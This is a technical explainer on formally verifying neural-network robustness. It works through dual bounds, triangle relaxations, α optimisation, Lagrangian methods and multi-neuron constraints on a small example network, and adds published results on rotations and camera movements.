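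Rotation is harder because each pixel value follows an irregular curve as the angle changes and different parts of the image pass over it. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, enclose each curve between two straight lines, which a verifier can handle. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the image at a few sample angles and fits a line below the sampled values. The curve could still dip below the line between samples, so the tool also computes a limit L on how fast the gap between curve and line can change. On an interval of width d, the gap can't be smaller than

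gap at the midpoint − L × d/2.

If the gap at the midpoint is 0.03, L is 1 per degree and d is 0.1°, the smallest possible gap is −0.02. Lowering the line by 0.02 makes it a guaranteed lower bound on that interval. The tool checks all the intervals at once on a graphics processor. For digits rotated by up to 30° either way, this cut the time per image from 211 seconds, with the earlier tool DeepG, to 0.4 seconds.

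Splitting the range of angles into pieces and verifying each one separately tightens the linear bounds. Reducing the pieces from 6° to 1° raised the share of certified digit images from 86% to 98%. But an image is certified only if every piece is verified. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) split rotations of up to 40° either way into 200 pieces and verified 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the images.

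*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to camera movements. The team works at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. Their formulas apply to mostly flat scenes, such as a road sign or a runway.

| Change | Images | Share certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 30° either way | MNIST digits | 98% | Cohen and colleagues |
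| Rotation by up to 10° either way | CIFAR10 | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Rotation by up to 5° either way | TinyImageNet, small photographs | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Camera turns sideways by up to 1° | MNIST digits | 76% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera turns sideways by up to 10° | MNIST digits | 0% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera moves by up to 10 cm | Runways | 16% | Durand and colleagues |
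| Camera rotates by up to 1° | Runways | 1% | Durand and colleagues |
| Camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to 1 m | Traffic signs | 0% | Durand and colleagues |

The runway classifier shows a pilot whether the runway is visible, and its developers had not trained it for robustness. The traffic-sign result is low partly because 178 verification runs timed out without an answer. Even so, figures this low provide little basis for approval.

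Such properties also contain choices that are easy to overlook. When a camera turns, parts of the scene outside the original image come into view, and the property has to specify how to fill them in. On CIFAR10, with turns of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of the images with a black fill and 42% with a mirrored copy of the image's edge.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) noted that its verifier could handle blur, or any other change, if the possible results form a union of flat-sided shapes. The blur in the wildfire detector is too irregular for that, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's simulation of it. This network takes four numbers: the two coordinates of the fire's position within a pixel, the width of the blur and the intensity of the fire. It produces a patch of 5 by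 5 pixels, which is inserted into a recorded background image, and the resulting image goes to the detector. The verifier must prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of the four numbers.

This proof was much harder than one in which only the fire's intensity varies, where every query took less than five minutes. It also applies directly only to the second network's imitation of the blur. The manufacturer checked the simulation against laboratory measurements, but the second network adds further error. The certificate holds for the real sensor only if someone bounds that error and includes it in the set of inputs.

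### What certified accuracy estimates

Each certificate is a proof, but certified accuracy is a statistic computed from a sample. If 9,418 of 10,000 test inputs count towards it, the standard error is

√(0.9418 × 0.0582 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0023.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the share for inputs from the same source is 94.2%, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. Samples are often much smaller. Cohen and colleagues used 100 images for each rotation result in the table, so their 65% for CIFAR10 is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

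The interval applies only to inputs drawn independently from the same source as the test set, so it does not cover a different camera, country or season. It can also be misleading when the test inputs resemble each other. Ten thousand video frames from 50 drives contain long runs of nearly identical images, so the uncertainty may be closer to that of 50 independent inputs. An average can also hide poor results in a small group. If 300 of the 10,000 images show signs at night and half of those have no certificate, the overall figure falls by only 1.5 percentage points. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each operating condition would expose the problem.

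### From single inputs to a whole operating region

Proving a property over a whole operating region covers every input the module could receive in that region, which certifying more test images cannot do. Engineers can specify such a region when the inputs are a few physical quantities with known ranges, such as the distances and speeds in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But nobody knows how to write limits on pixel values that include every image of a stop sign and nothing else.

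One way around this is to compare inputs with each other. Roy and colleagues explain that a version 2.0 query can declare two copies of the same network, each with its own input. Engineers can use such a query to check whether any two inputs within ε of each other get different answers. Such a pair always exists for a classifier with a continuous range of inputs and at least two answers, because inputs just on either side of a class boundary get different answers. Engineers therefore have to weaken the requirement that nearby inputs get the same answer, for example by applying it only where the margin at one of the inputs is large.

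Two copies of the network can also express the requirement that an output never falls as an input rises. Refaeli and colleagues want the detector's score not to fall as a fire becomes more intense, but they verify a simpler property, that every stronger fire scores at least as high as the original one against the same background. This needs only one copy of the network, with intensity as its single input. The proof covers a continuous range of intensities, but only for the recorded backgrounds and fire patterns they used. Sampling is again needed to estimate how often the proof would succeed over new terrain.

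## Computing the dual bound, with a worked example

Wong and Kolter compute a dual bound in four steps. They bound each neuron's input over the whole ball, replace every unstable ReLU with a triangle, write the relaxed problem as a linear program, and evaluate its dual with one backward pass through a modified copy of the network. The following network is small enough to check every step by hand.

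It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons with the inputs

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The neurons output z₁ = max(0, a₁) and z₂ = max(0, a₂), and the scores for the three classes are

y₁ = z₁, y₂ = z₂ and y₃ = 1 − z₂.

At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, so the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The network correctly chooses class 1, with a margin of 1 over each of the other classes. We want to prove that class 1 keeps the highest score throughout the maximum-norm ball of radius ε = 0.4, where x₁ runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9.

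### Intermediate bounds

The relaxation of a neuron depends on a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on its input over the ball. These limits are the intermediate bounds. In the first hidden layer, every neuron's input is a linear function of x, so the formula for linear classifiers gives exact limits: the value at the centre of the ball, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 2 for both neurons here, so each input can move by 0.8 in either direction:

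- a₁ lies between 0.7 and 2.3.
- a₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3.

The first neuron is active everywhere in the ball, so z₁ = a₁ and nothing needs relaxing. The second neuron is unstable.

### The triangle

For an unstable neuron with input a and output z, the triangle consists of all points that satisfy three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The first two describe the lower edges, which follow the ReLU itself. The third describes the upper edge, a straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). For the second neuron, the slope of that line is 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125, so

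z₂ ≤ 0.8125(a₂ + 0.3).

Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU curve between the two limits. It is therefore the tightest convex relaxation possible when each neuron is relaxed separately.

The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where its height is −uℓ/(u − ℓ). For the second neuron, this height is 0.24375, but looser limits of −1 and 2, which would still be valid, would raise it to 0.667. The tightness of the intermediate bounds therefore affects the final result as much as the shape of the relaxation does.

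### The linear program

Each wrong class has its own linear program. Against class 2, the margin is z₁ − z₂, and the program is:

- minimise z₁ − z₂
- subject to 0.6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.4 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.9,
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂,
- z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and z₂ ≤ 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3).

A standard solver finds the minimum of this program immediately. But for a real image classifier, the program has a variable for every neuron, and each image needs a separate program for every wrong class. Wong and Kolter considered solving these programs impractical, so they looked for good multipliers for the dual instead.

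The multipliers for class 2 are easy to find. The margin falls as z₂ rises, so a lower bound on the margin requires an upper bound on z₂, and only the upper edge of the triangle supplies one. Substituting it gives

z₁ − z₂ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

The right side is linear in the inputs and both coefficients are positive, so it is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. The margin over class 2 is therefore at least 0.05 everywhere in the ball. The dual multipliers are 1 for the upper edge, 0.1875 for x₁ ≥ 0.6 and 1.8125 for x₂ ≥ 0.1.

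Against class 3, the margin is z₁ − (1 − z₂) = z₁ + z₂ − 1. This margin falls as z₂ falls, so it needs a lower bound on z₂. The triangle has two lower edges, z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ a₂, and any mixture of them is also a valid lower bound. If the second edge has weight α and the first has weight 1 − α, the mixture is z₂ ≥ αa₂. With α = 0.8125,

z₁ + z₂ − 1 ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + 0.8125(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 1.8125x₁ + 0.1875x₂ − 1,

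which is at least 0.10625 in the ball. Class 1 beats both other classes, so the input has a certificate.

### The dual network

In a deeper network, the same substitutions start at the scores and move back one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. Wong and Kolter show that this procedure is almost the same as backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients.

Count the input as layer 1 and the scores as layer k, and let Wᵢ and bᵢ be the weights and biases between layers i and i + 1. Let c be the vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the chosen wrong class and 0 elsewhere, so that multiplying the scores by c gives the margin. The pass starts with νₖ = −c. To cross a linear layer, it multiplies by the transposed weights:

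ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁.

Each hidden neuron then converts its own entry ν̂ into ν by a rule that depends on its limits:

- If ℓ ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and ν = ν̂.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and ν = 0.
- If the neuron is unstable and ν̂ is positive, ν = ν̂ × u/(u − ℓ).
- If the neuron is unstable and ν̂ is negative, ν = αν̂, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Backpropagation uses a factor of 1 if the neuron is active at the current input and 0 if it is not. The modified copy, which Wong and Kolter call the dual network, also uses factors between 0 and 1 for unstable neurons. The sign of ν̂ determines which side of the triangle applies. Because the pass starts from −c, a positive ν̂ means the margin falls as the neuron's output rises, so the upper edge applies.

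Against class 2, the pass starts with ν₃ = (−1, 1, 0). The first hidden neuron contributes only to the first score, and the second contributes to the second score with weight 1 and to the third with weight −1, so ν̂₂ = (−1, 1). The first neuron is active and keeps its −1. The second is unstable with a positive entry, so it multiplies that entry by 0.8125, which gives ν₂ = (−1, 0.8125). Crossing the first layer of weights gives

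ν̂₁ = (−1 + 0.8125, −1 − 0.8125) = (−0.1875, −1.8125).

These are the coefficients from the hand substitution, with their signs reversed. Against class 3, the values are ν₃ = (−1, 0, 1), ν̂₂ = (−1, −1), ν₂ = (−1, −0.8125) and ν̂₁ = (−1.8125, −0.1875).

### The four terms of J

The dual bound is the value of the dual objective J, which the program computes from the stored results of the pass:

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ × max(0, ν).

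The first sum runs over all linear layers and the last over all unstable neurons. The expression ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂₁.

| Term | What it contributes | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ | The biases | 0 | −1 |
| −xᵀν̂₁ | The linear part at the original input | 1.09375 | 1.90625 |
| −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ | The largest loss from moving within the ball | −0.8 | −0.8 |
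| Σ ℓ × max(0, ν) | The penalty for unstable neurons | −0.24375 | 0 |
| J | The dual bound | 0.05 | 0.10625 |

Without unstable neurons, the last term disappears and J is the exact worst-case margin of a linear classifier. Each unstable neuron with a positive ν̂ adds a penalty of ν̂ times the height of its triangle. In the class 2 column, ν̂ is 1, so the penalty equals the height, 0.24375. As ε grows, more neurons become unstable and their triangles get taller, so J falls faster than it would for a linear classifier.

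Other norms need only two changes: the dual norm replaces the sum of absolute values in the third term, and the intermediate bounds have to use the same norm. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, state that the dual norm for a p-norm ball is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is therefore its own dual. For a Euclidean ball of radius 0.4, the example gives J = 0.19 against class 2, and the true worst-case margin is 0.2. The dual bound is usually looser than this for Euclidean balls, because in a large layer, separate limits on each neuron describe a box whose corners lie far outside the ball.

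If the inputs also have physical limits, the second and third terms should use each input's own range. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are pixel values that cannot exceed 1, x₁ ranges only from 0.6 to 1, and the upper limit on a₂ falls from 1.3 to 0.9. The slope becomes 0.75, and J against class 2 doubles to 0.10. The lowest point of the linear bound is still (0.6, 0.1), so the entire improvement comes from the smaller triangle.

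The sign convention in the last rule for unstable neurons varies between sources. Wong and Kolter write the rule as −α[ν̂]₋ in their main theorem, where [ν̂]₋ is the absolute value of the negative part. Liu and colleagues write +α[ν̂]₋ and treat [ν̂]₋ as negative, as do Wong and Kolter in one appendix. Both versions mean αν̂, but a program that combines the formula from one with the definition from the other reverses the sign, and J against class 3 drops from 0.10625 to −0.95.

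### Why any α gives a valid bound

The proof relies on one inequality, max(0, a) ≥ αa for every α from 0 to 1. If a is positive, αa is at most a, and if a is negative, αa is at most 0. The inequality fails for α outside that range. For example, 1.5a is greater than a for every positive a. A program that adjusts α must therefore keep it between 0 and 1. The inequality is standard in current verifiers, such as the one in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks bounds of this type in the proof assistant Lean.

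Keeping α as a variable in the class 3 calculation gives J = 0.5α − 0.3. The bound is −0.3 at α = 0, 0.10625 at α = 0.8125 and 0.2 at α = 1. All three are valid because none exceeds the true worst-case margin of 0.2, but the bound proves robustness only when α is above 0.6. Against class 2, α has no effect because the unstable neuron's ν̂ is positive.

Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the upper edge. An unstable neuron then multiplies ν̂ by the same factor whether ν̂ is positive or negative, so the whole backward pass is linear, and a program can process many wrong classes or neurons together as one matrix. In the example, α = 1 adds no penalty and gives the exact answer, which contradicts the other reason they give for their choice in the appendix, that a larger α would add a penalty to the bound. Later methods search for the best α for each neuron.

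Several well-known methods perform the same calculation with different choices of α. Salman and colleagues show that α = u/(u − ℓ) reproduces Fast-Lin, and that choosing α separately for each neuron according to its limits reproduces CROWN, which many current verifiers build on. These methods start from linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron instead of from duality, so their papers and manuals may not mention a dual.

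The dual bounds for the two wrong classes in the example are loose for different reasons. Against class 2, the linear program reaches its minimum at (0.6, 0.1), where a₂ = 0.5. The real neuron outputs 0.5 there, but the triangle allows 0.65, and this excess of 0.15 accounts for the whole gap between the bound of 0.05 and the true worst-case margin of 0.2. The dual bound already equals the linear program's minimum, so a solver could not improve it. Against class 3, the linear program's minimum equals the true worst-case margin, also 0.2, so the dual bound is loose only because of the choice of α.

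### Corollary 1 and its wording

Corollary 1 in Wong and Kolter's paper turns J into a certificate. It evaluates J for every class and collects the results in a vector, which is (0, 0.05, 0.10625) in the example. The corollary states the condition on this vector in two ways, neither of which is quite right. The formula requires the vector to be ≥ 0, while the explanation in brackets says that all its elements "must be greater than zero".

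The entry for the correct class is always 0 because it compares the class with itself. This makes c zero, so every ν in the backward pass is zero, and so is J. A program that takes the wording literally and requires every entry to be positive would therefore reject every input.

A program that follows the formula would accept a bound of zero for a wrong class, even though that class can then tie with the predicted one, as happens for the linear classifier with margin 2x₁ − x₂ at radius 0.5. The appendix limits the corollary to wrong classes but keeps the ≥ sign, and its proof shows only that no other class scores higher than the predicted one.

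The condition should be J > 0 for every class except the correct one, so an implementation should remove that class's entry before testing whether the rest are positive. The example passes, with values of 0.05 and 0.10625.

### Intermediate bounds in deeper networks

The simple formula for ℓ and u works only in the first hidden layer. In later layers, a neuron's input depends on the outputs of earlier ReLUs, so finding its exact limits is as hard as the original verification problem. But J provides a lower bound on any linear function of a layer's outputs, including the input to a neuron in the next layer. To find ℓ, Wong and Kolter cut the network off at that neuron and treat its input as the quantity to minimise. To find u, they minimise the negative of that input and reverse the sign of the result.

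Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with a neuron that receives z₁ − z₂. Its lower limit is 0.05, the bound against class 2. The same coefficients give its upper limit. The linear part is 1.09375 at the centre and can rise by 0.8 within the ball, and the lower edge of the triangle adds no penalty, so u = 1.89375. Because its lower limit is positive, the neuron is always active and needs no triangle. Interval arithmetic would give limits of −0.6 and 2.3, which would make the neuron unstable and loosen every later bound.

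The calculation proceeds layer by layer, since the limits for the second hidden layer depend on the triangles in the first, the limits for the third depend on the triangles in the first two, and so on up to the scores. Chiu and colleagues present this as a proof by induction. The base case is the input, where the bound over the ball is exact. For the inductive step, if the method gives a valid lower bound for every linear function of one layer's outputs, it gives valid limits for the next layer's inputs, and with them a valid lower bound for every linear function of that layer's outputs.

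One invalid limit can therefore invalidate the certificate. If an engineer estimates a neuron's range by running the network on many samples from the ball, the neuron may exceed that range at points that were not sampled. If it does, the triangle no longer contains the real neuron, and J may be positive for an input that is not robust. Limits that are wider than necessary only make the bound looser.

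### What the calculation costs

Once the intermediate bounds are known, one backward pass gives J for a wrong class. Most of the computation goes into the intermediate bounds, because every neuron needs its own limits. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives CROWN's running time as O(m²n³) for a network of m layers with n neurons each. For each layer, the program makes a backward pass through up to m earlier layers, and each step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. Doubling the depth therefore makes the running time four times as long, and doubling the width makes it eight times as long. Classifying one image takes only about mn² operations. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, bounding the network around one image therefore takes on the order of 5,000 times as many operations as classifying it.

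Part of this computation comes from the absolute values in J. A program can propagate the biases through the network as a single vector because their effects add up. But to compute ‖ν̂₁‖₁ for every neuron in a layer, it needs the separate effect of every input on every neuron. Wong and Kolter's method requires one pass for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron, which they called infeasible for ImageNet-sized images.

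In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduce the computation from quadratic to linear in the number of hidden neurons by estimating the absolute sums. They multiply the entries of ν̂₁ by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution and add up the results. The median absolute value of such a total equals ‖ν̂₁‖₁, so a moderate number of random draws gives a good estimate without computing each entry. They use these estimates in training, where the bound is a loss to minimise. But an estimate can be too low, which would make J too high, so a certificate requires the exact sums. The same paper extends the dual network to other activation functions and to networks with skip connections, in which a layer also receives the outputs of layers further back.

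Current programs save time by computing accurate limits only for neurons that may be unstable. A stable neuron's limits don't appear in J, so it is enough to know that both have the same sign. Luna, the program in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), first computes rough limits for all neurons with interval arithmetic, then makes backward passes only for those that still look unstable. A faster option skips these passes but gives looser bounds. Much of the work can also run in parallel on graphics processors. Chiu and colleagues report that methods of this kind now handle networks with millions of neurons, but that the bounds usually become much less effective as the radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly.

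### Comparison with interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation is a cheaper way to get a valid bound. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron forward through the network and never looks back at the input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

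new centre = Wμ + b and new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is simply applied to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as classifying two images.

In the example, the hidden inputs have the same limits as before because both methods are exact in the first layer. The ReLUs then give z₁ between 0.7 and 2.3 and z₂ between 0 and 1.3. The smallest margin over class 2 that these ranges allow is 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, which is negative and so does not certify robustness.

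The bound is low because it combines outputs that cannot occur together. For z₁ to be 0.7, x₁ must be 0.6, but for z₂ to be 1.3, x₁ must be 1.4. The dual bound expresses both neurons in terms of x₁ and x₂ before minimizing, which removes most of this conflict. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives a simpler case. Two hidden values each range from −2 to 2, and their sum always equals 2x₁, which also ranges from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic treats the values as independent and gives their sum a range from −4 to 4.

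Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of this error by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose two scores are z₁ + 1 and z₁, so the margin is always 1. If the program bounds the scores separately, they range from 1.7 to 3.3 and from 0.7 to 2.3, which gives a lower bound of 1.7 − 2.3 = −0.6 on the margin. If it subtracts the weights first, z₁ cancels out and the bound is 1. Merging makes no difference in the three-class example, because class 1 shares no neuron with the other two.

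For the margin over class 2, the comparison is:

| Method | Value at ε = 0.4 | Value as a function of ε | Positive for radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.6 | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| Dual bound | 0.05 | 1.25 − 3ε, for ε of at least 0.25 | 0.417 |
| True worst-case margin | 0.2 | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

Below a radius of 0.25, no neuron is unstable and the dual bound is exact. Above that radius, the bound falls by 3 for each unit of radius and the true margin falls by 2. Between 0.417 and 0.5, the input is robust but the dual bound is too low to prove it. Class 3 doesn't change the certified radius of either method, because its interval bound also reaches zero at 0.25 and its dual bound with the fixed α stays positive until about 0.445. Larger networks have no such simple formulas, so Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function reaches zero, to find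 the largest radius at which J still gives a certificate. They need five or six steps per input.

Interval bounds get looser with depth, because interval arithmetic treats each layer's outputs as independent. Wong and Kolter tested a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. One output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85 over a small ball of inputs. The triangle relaxation gave a range close to this, but bounding each layer separately gave −11.68 to 13.47. Interval bounds are still useful for finding stable neurons, and for training, where the network can adapt to them.

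### How much accuracy the dual bound gives up

Salman and colleagues measured the loss on MNIST digits for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They compared three ways of proving robustness. The first was Wong and Kolter's dual bound with fixed α. The second solved the linear program exactly for the margins and for every intermediate bound. The third was a complete verifier, run with a one-hour limit, that used mixed-integer programming to treat each ReLU exactly.

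| Training | Radius | Certified by the dual bound | Certified by the exact linear program | Certified by the complete verifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| To maximise the dual bound | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the first two networks, solving the linear program exactly certifies about 9 or 10 percentage points more images than the dual bound. The complete verifier adds another 13 points for the first network and 27 for the second, although it ran out of time on some images. Most of the loss therefore comes from the triangle relaxation, as it does against class 2 in the example, and better multipliers can recover only the rest. For the network trained with the dual bound, the dual bound comes within 4 points of the complete verifier,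 which finished on every image.

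## Tightening a bound that is not positive

At a radius of 0.45, the example network from the previous section is still robust, but the dual bound with the fixed multiplier no longer proves it. The input x₁ now runs from 0.55 to 1.45 and x₂ from 0.05 to 0.95, so the unstable neuron's input a₂ lies between −0.4 and 1.4. The fixed multiplier is α = 1.4/1.8, or about 0.778.

| Wrong class | Dual bound, α = 0.778 | Dual bound, α = 1 | True worst-case margin |
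|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.011 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A better multiplier completes the proof against class 3, but no multiplier can complete it against class 2, because the relaxed problem has a minimum of −0.1. At the input (0.55, 0.05), z₁ is 0.6 and the triangle allows z₂ = 0.7, although the real neuron outputs 0.5. An engineer who finds a relaxed point like this, with a margin of zero or less, can stop looking for better multipliers and change the relaxation instead.

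### Optimising α

Against class 3, the dual bound is J = 0.5α − 0.4, so every α above 0.8 proves robustness. A program can find such a value by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves α in the direction that raises J. The slope of 0.5 is the value of a₂ at (0.55, 0.05), where the linear bound is lowest. The program raises α if a₂ is positive at that point and lowers it if a₂ is negative. With a step size of 0.1, one step takes α from 0.778 to 0.828 and J from −0.011 to 0.014. If a step takes α above 1 or below 0, the program must reset it to the limit it crossed.

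CROWN avoids the search by setting α to 1 if u is larger than −ℓ, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the neuron's upper and lower lines. In the example it gives α = 1, which is the best value against class 3. But the rule gives the same α whichever quantity is being bounded, and the best α can differ between quantities. For a neuron in a second hidden layer that receives only z₂, α = 1 gives a lower limit of −0.4, while α = 0 gives the exact limit, 0. α-CROWN, a later version, starts from CROWN's values and improves them by gradient ascent, separately for each quantity it bounds.

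Better intermediate bounds can remove a relaxation. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives z₁ + z₂ − 1. With the fixed α, the lower bound on this input is −0.011, so the neuron counts as unstable and needs a triangle relaxation. With α = 1, the lower bound is 0.1, so the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation.

Each ascent step repeats the backward pass and computes its gradient, so 100 steps take about as much computation as a few hundred passes. Optimising the intermediate bounds also takes memory, because each of these bounds can have its own α for every earlier unstable neuron. In a network with several hidden layers, J contains products of α values from different layers, so it has local maxima where the ascent can get stuck, although every value it reaches is still a valid bound.

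### The Lagrangian dual

Dvijotham and colleagues avoid local maxima with a different dual. They treat the network's input, each neuron's input and each neuron's output as separate variables, and charge a price when these disagree with the network's equations. Against class 2, the quantity to minimise in the example is

x₁ + x₂ − z₂ + μ(a₂ − (x₁ − x₂)) + λ(z₂ − max(0, a₂)).

In the real network both brackets are zero, so this expression equals the margin. Letting the variables vary independently within their limits cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on the margin for any multipliers μ and λ, positive or negative.

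The minimum is easy to compute because each variable has its own terms. With λ = 1, z₂ cancels out. With μ = 0.5, the inputs contribute 0.35 at (0.55, 0.05) and a₂ contributes −0.7 at its upper limit of 1.4, so the bound is −0.35. These inputs imply a₂ = 0.5, and the difference, 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, is the slope of the bound with respect to μ. A step of 0.3 times the slope raises μ to 0.77 and the bound to −0.107. The best value, μ = 0.778, gives a bound of −0.1.

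The bound is a concave function of the dual variables, so it has no local maxima below the best value. The dual variables can also take any real value. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so an engineer can spend a fixed time on each neuron's limits and use whatever the program has found by then.

The method only has to compute a one-dimensional minimum for each neuron, so it also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Dvijotham and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class. For image classifiers with smooth activations, the guaranteed error rates nearly matched the error rates under attack up to a radius of about 2/255.

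### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut the network into larger pieces, each containing one layer of relaxed ReLUs and the linear layer after it. Neighbouring pieces have their own copies of the neuron inputs they share, and the objective penalizes only disagreement between the copies. This removes λ, because the triangle now links a₂ and z₂ directly. In the example, with μ = 0.778, the Lagrangian dual gives a bound of −0.38 for a poor choice of λ = 0.8, while decomposition gives −0.1.

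Bunel and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks and the same dual variables, decomposition gives a bound at least as high as the one from the Lagrangian dual. Both methods have the same best value, so the advantage of decomposition is speed. They compared the methods inside a complete verifier based on case splitting. The verifier had one hour for each property of three CIFAR10 networks, with a radius chosen separately for each image.

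| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs solved exactly by Gurobi | 1,589 s, 11% timed out | 2,912 s, 51% | 3,007 s, 54% |
| Lagrangian dual | 427 s, 7% | 1,049 s, 20% | 509 s, 10% |
| Decomposition | 369 s, 6% | 891 s, 18% | 385 s, 7% |

Gurobi, a commercial solver, ran on one processor, while the dual methods ran on a graphics card and bounded 200 to 300 cases at once. Much of their speed advantage over Gurobi therefore comes from the hardware. The comparison between the two dual methods is fairer, and decomposition took 14% to 24% less time than the other.

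### The single-neuron barrier

All the methods so far approach the same best value. Salman and colleagues proved that the best relaxation of each neuron separately, the dual of that relaxation, and the Lagrangian dual all have the same optimum when they use the same intermediate bounds. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and several other common activation functions.

The result holds for the Lagrangian dual even though it uses the true ReLU instead of a triangle, because its multiplier terms are linear. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex set containing the curve. In the example, with λ = 1, a₂ contributes μa₂ − max(0, a₂). The minimum is always at −0.4, 0 or 1.4, the values of a₂ at the triangle's corners.

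The exact linear program in the previous section's comparison reaches this best value, so it shows how much the barrier matters. Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve it. For networks trained on adversarial examples, the table adds two smaller radii to the earlier result at 0.1:

| Radius | Certified by the dual bound with fixed α | Certified by the exact linear program | Certified by a complete verifier |
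|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| 0.05 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% |
| 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% |

Better multipliers and intermediate bounds can gain at most the difference between the first two percentages, which is 3 to 10 points. The barrier reduces the result by 4 points at a radius of 0.03 and by 27 points at 0.1. The true reduction may be larger, because the complete verifier ran out of time on some images.

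The gap mentioned in the first section, where the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, applies to MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. For networks trained with the dual bound, the ratio was less than 1.5. These figures come from only ten images per dataset. They also overstate the barrier if the attack missed closer adversarial examples. The table does not have that problem, because the complete verifier's certificates are proofs.

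### Constraints on several neurons

One extra constraint is enough to prove robustness against class 2 in the example:

z₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.05.

It holds because x₂ is at least 0.05, so a₂ = x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ − 0.05. That limit is positive throughout the ball, so max(0, a₂) can't exceed it either. Substituting it into the margin gives

z₁ − z₂ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − 0.05) = x₂ + 0.05 ≥ 0.1,

which is the true worst-case margin. The same argument works at every radius below 0.5, whereas the triangle fails from 0.417.

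The constraint links two neurons, because x₁ is half the sum of a₁ and a₂. The triangle does not depend on a₁. It allows z₂ = 0.7 at a₂ = 0.5 because the point (0.5, 0.7) lies on the line between (−0.4, 0) and (1.4, 1.4). But a₂ reaches −0.4 or 1.4 only at inputs where a₁ is 1.5, while a₁ is 0.6 at the point where the relaxed margin is lowest.

Methods differ in which neurons they combine. An early one, k-ReLU, considers groups of up to k unstable neurons, so it would not help in the example, which has only one. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies a stronger version that also includes stable neurons, such as the first neuron in the example.

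Joint constraints take a lot of computation because a group of k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive states. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore computes them only for a small group and relaxes the other neurons separately. It chooses the group with rules that complete verifiers already use to pick a neuron for case splitting, since those rules are designed to find neurons whose relaxation is too loose. With this method added, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, and its running time fell by 17%.

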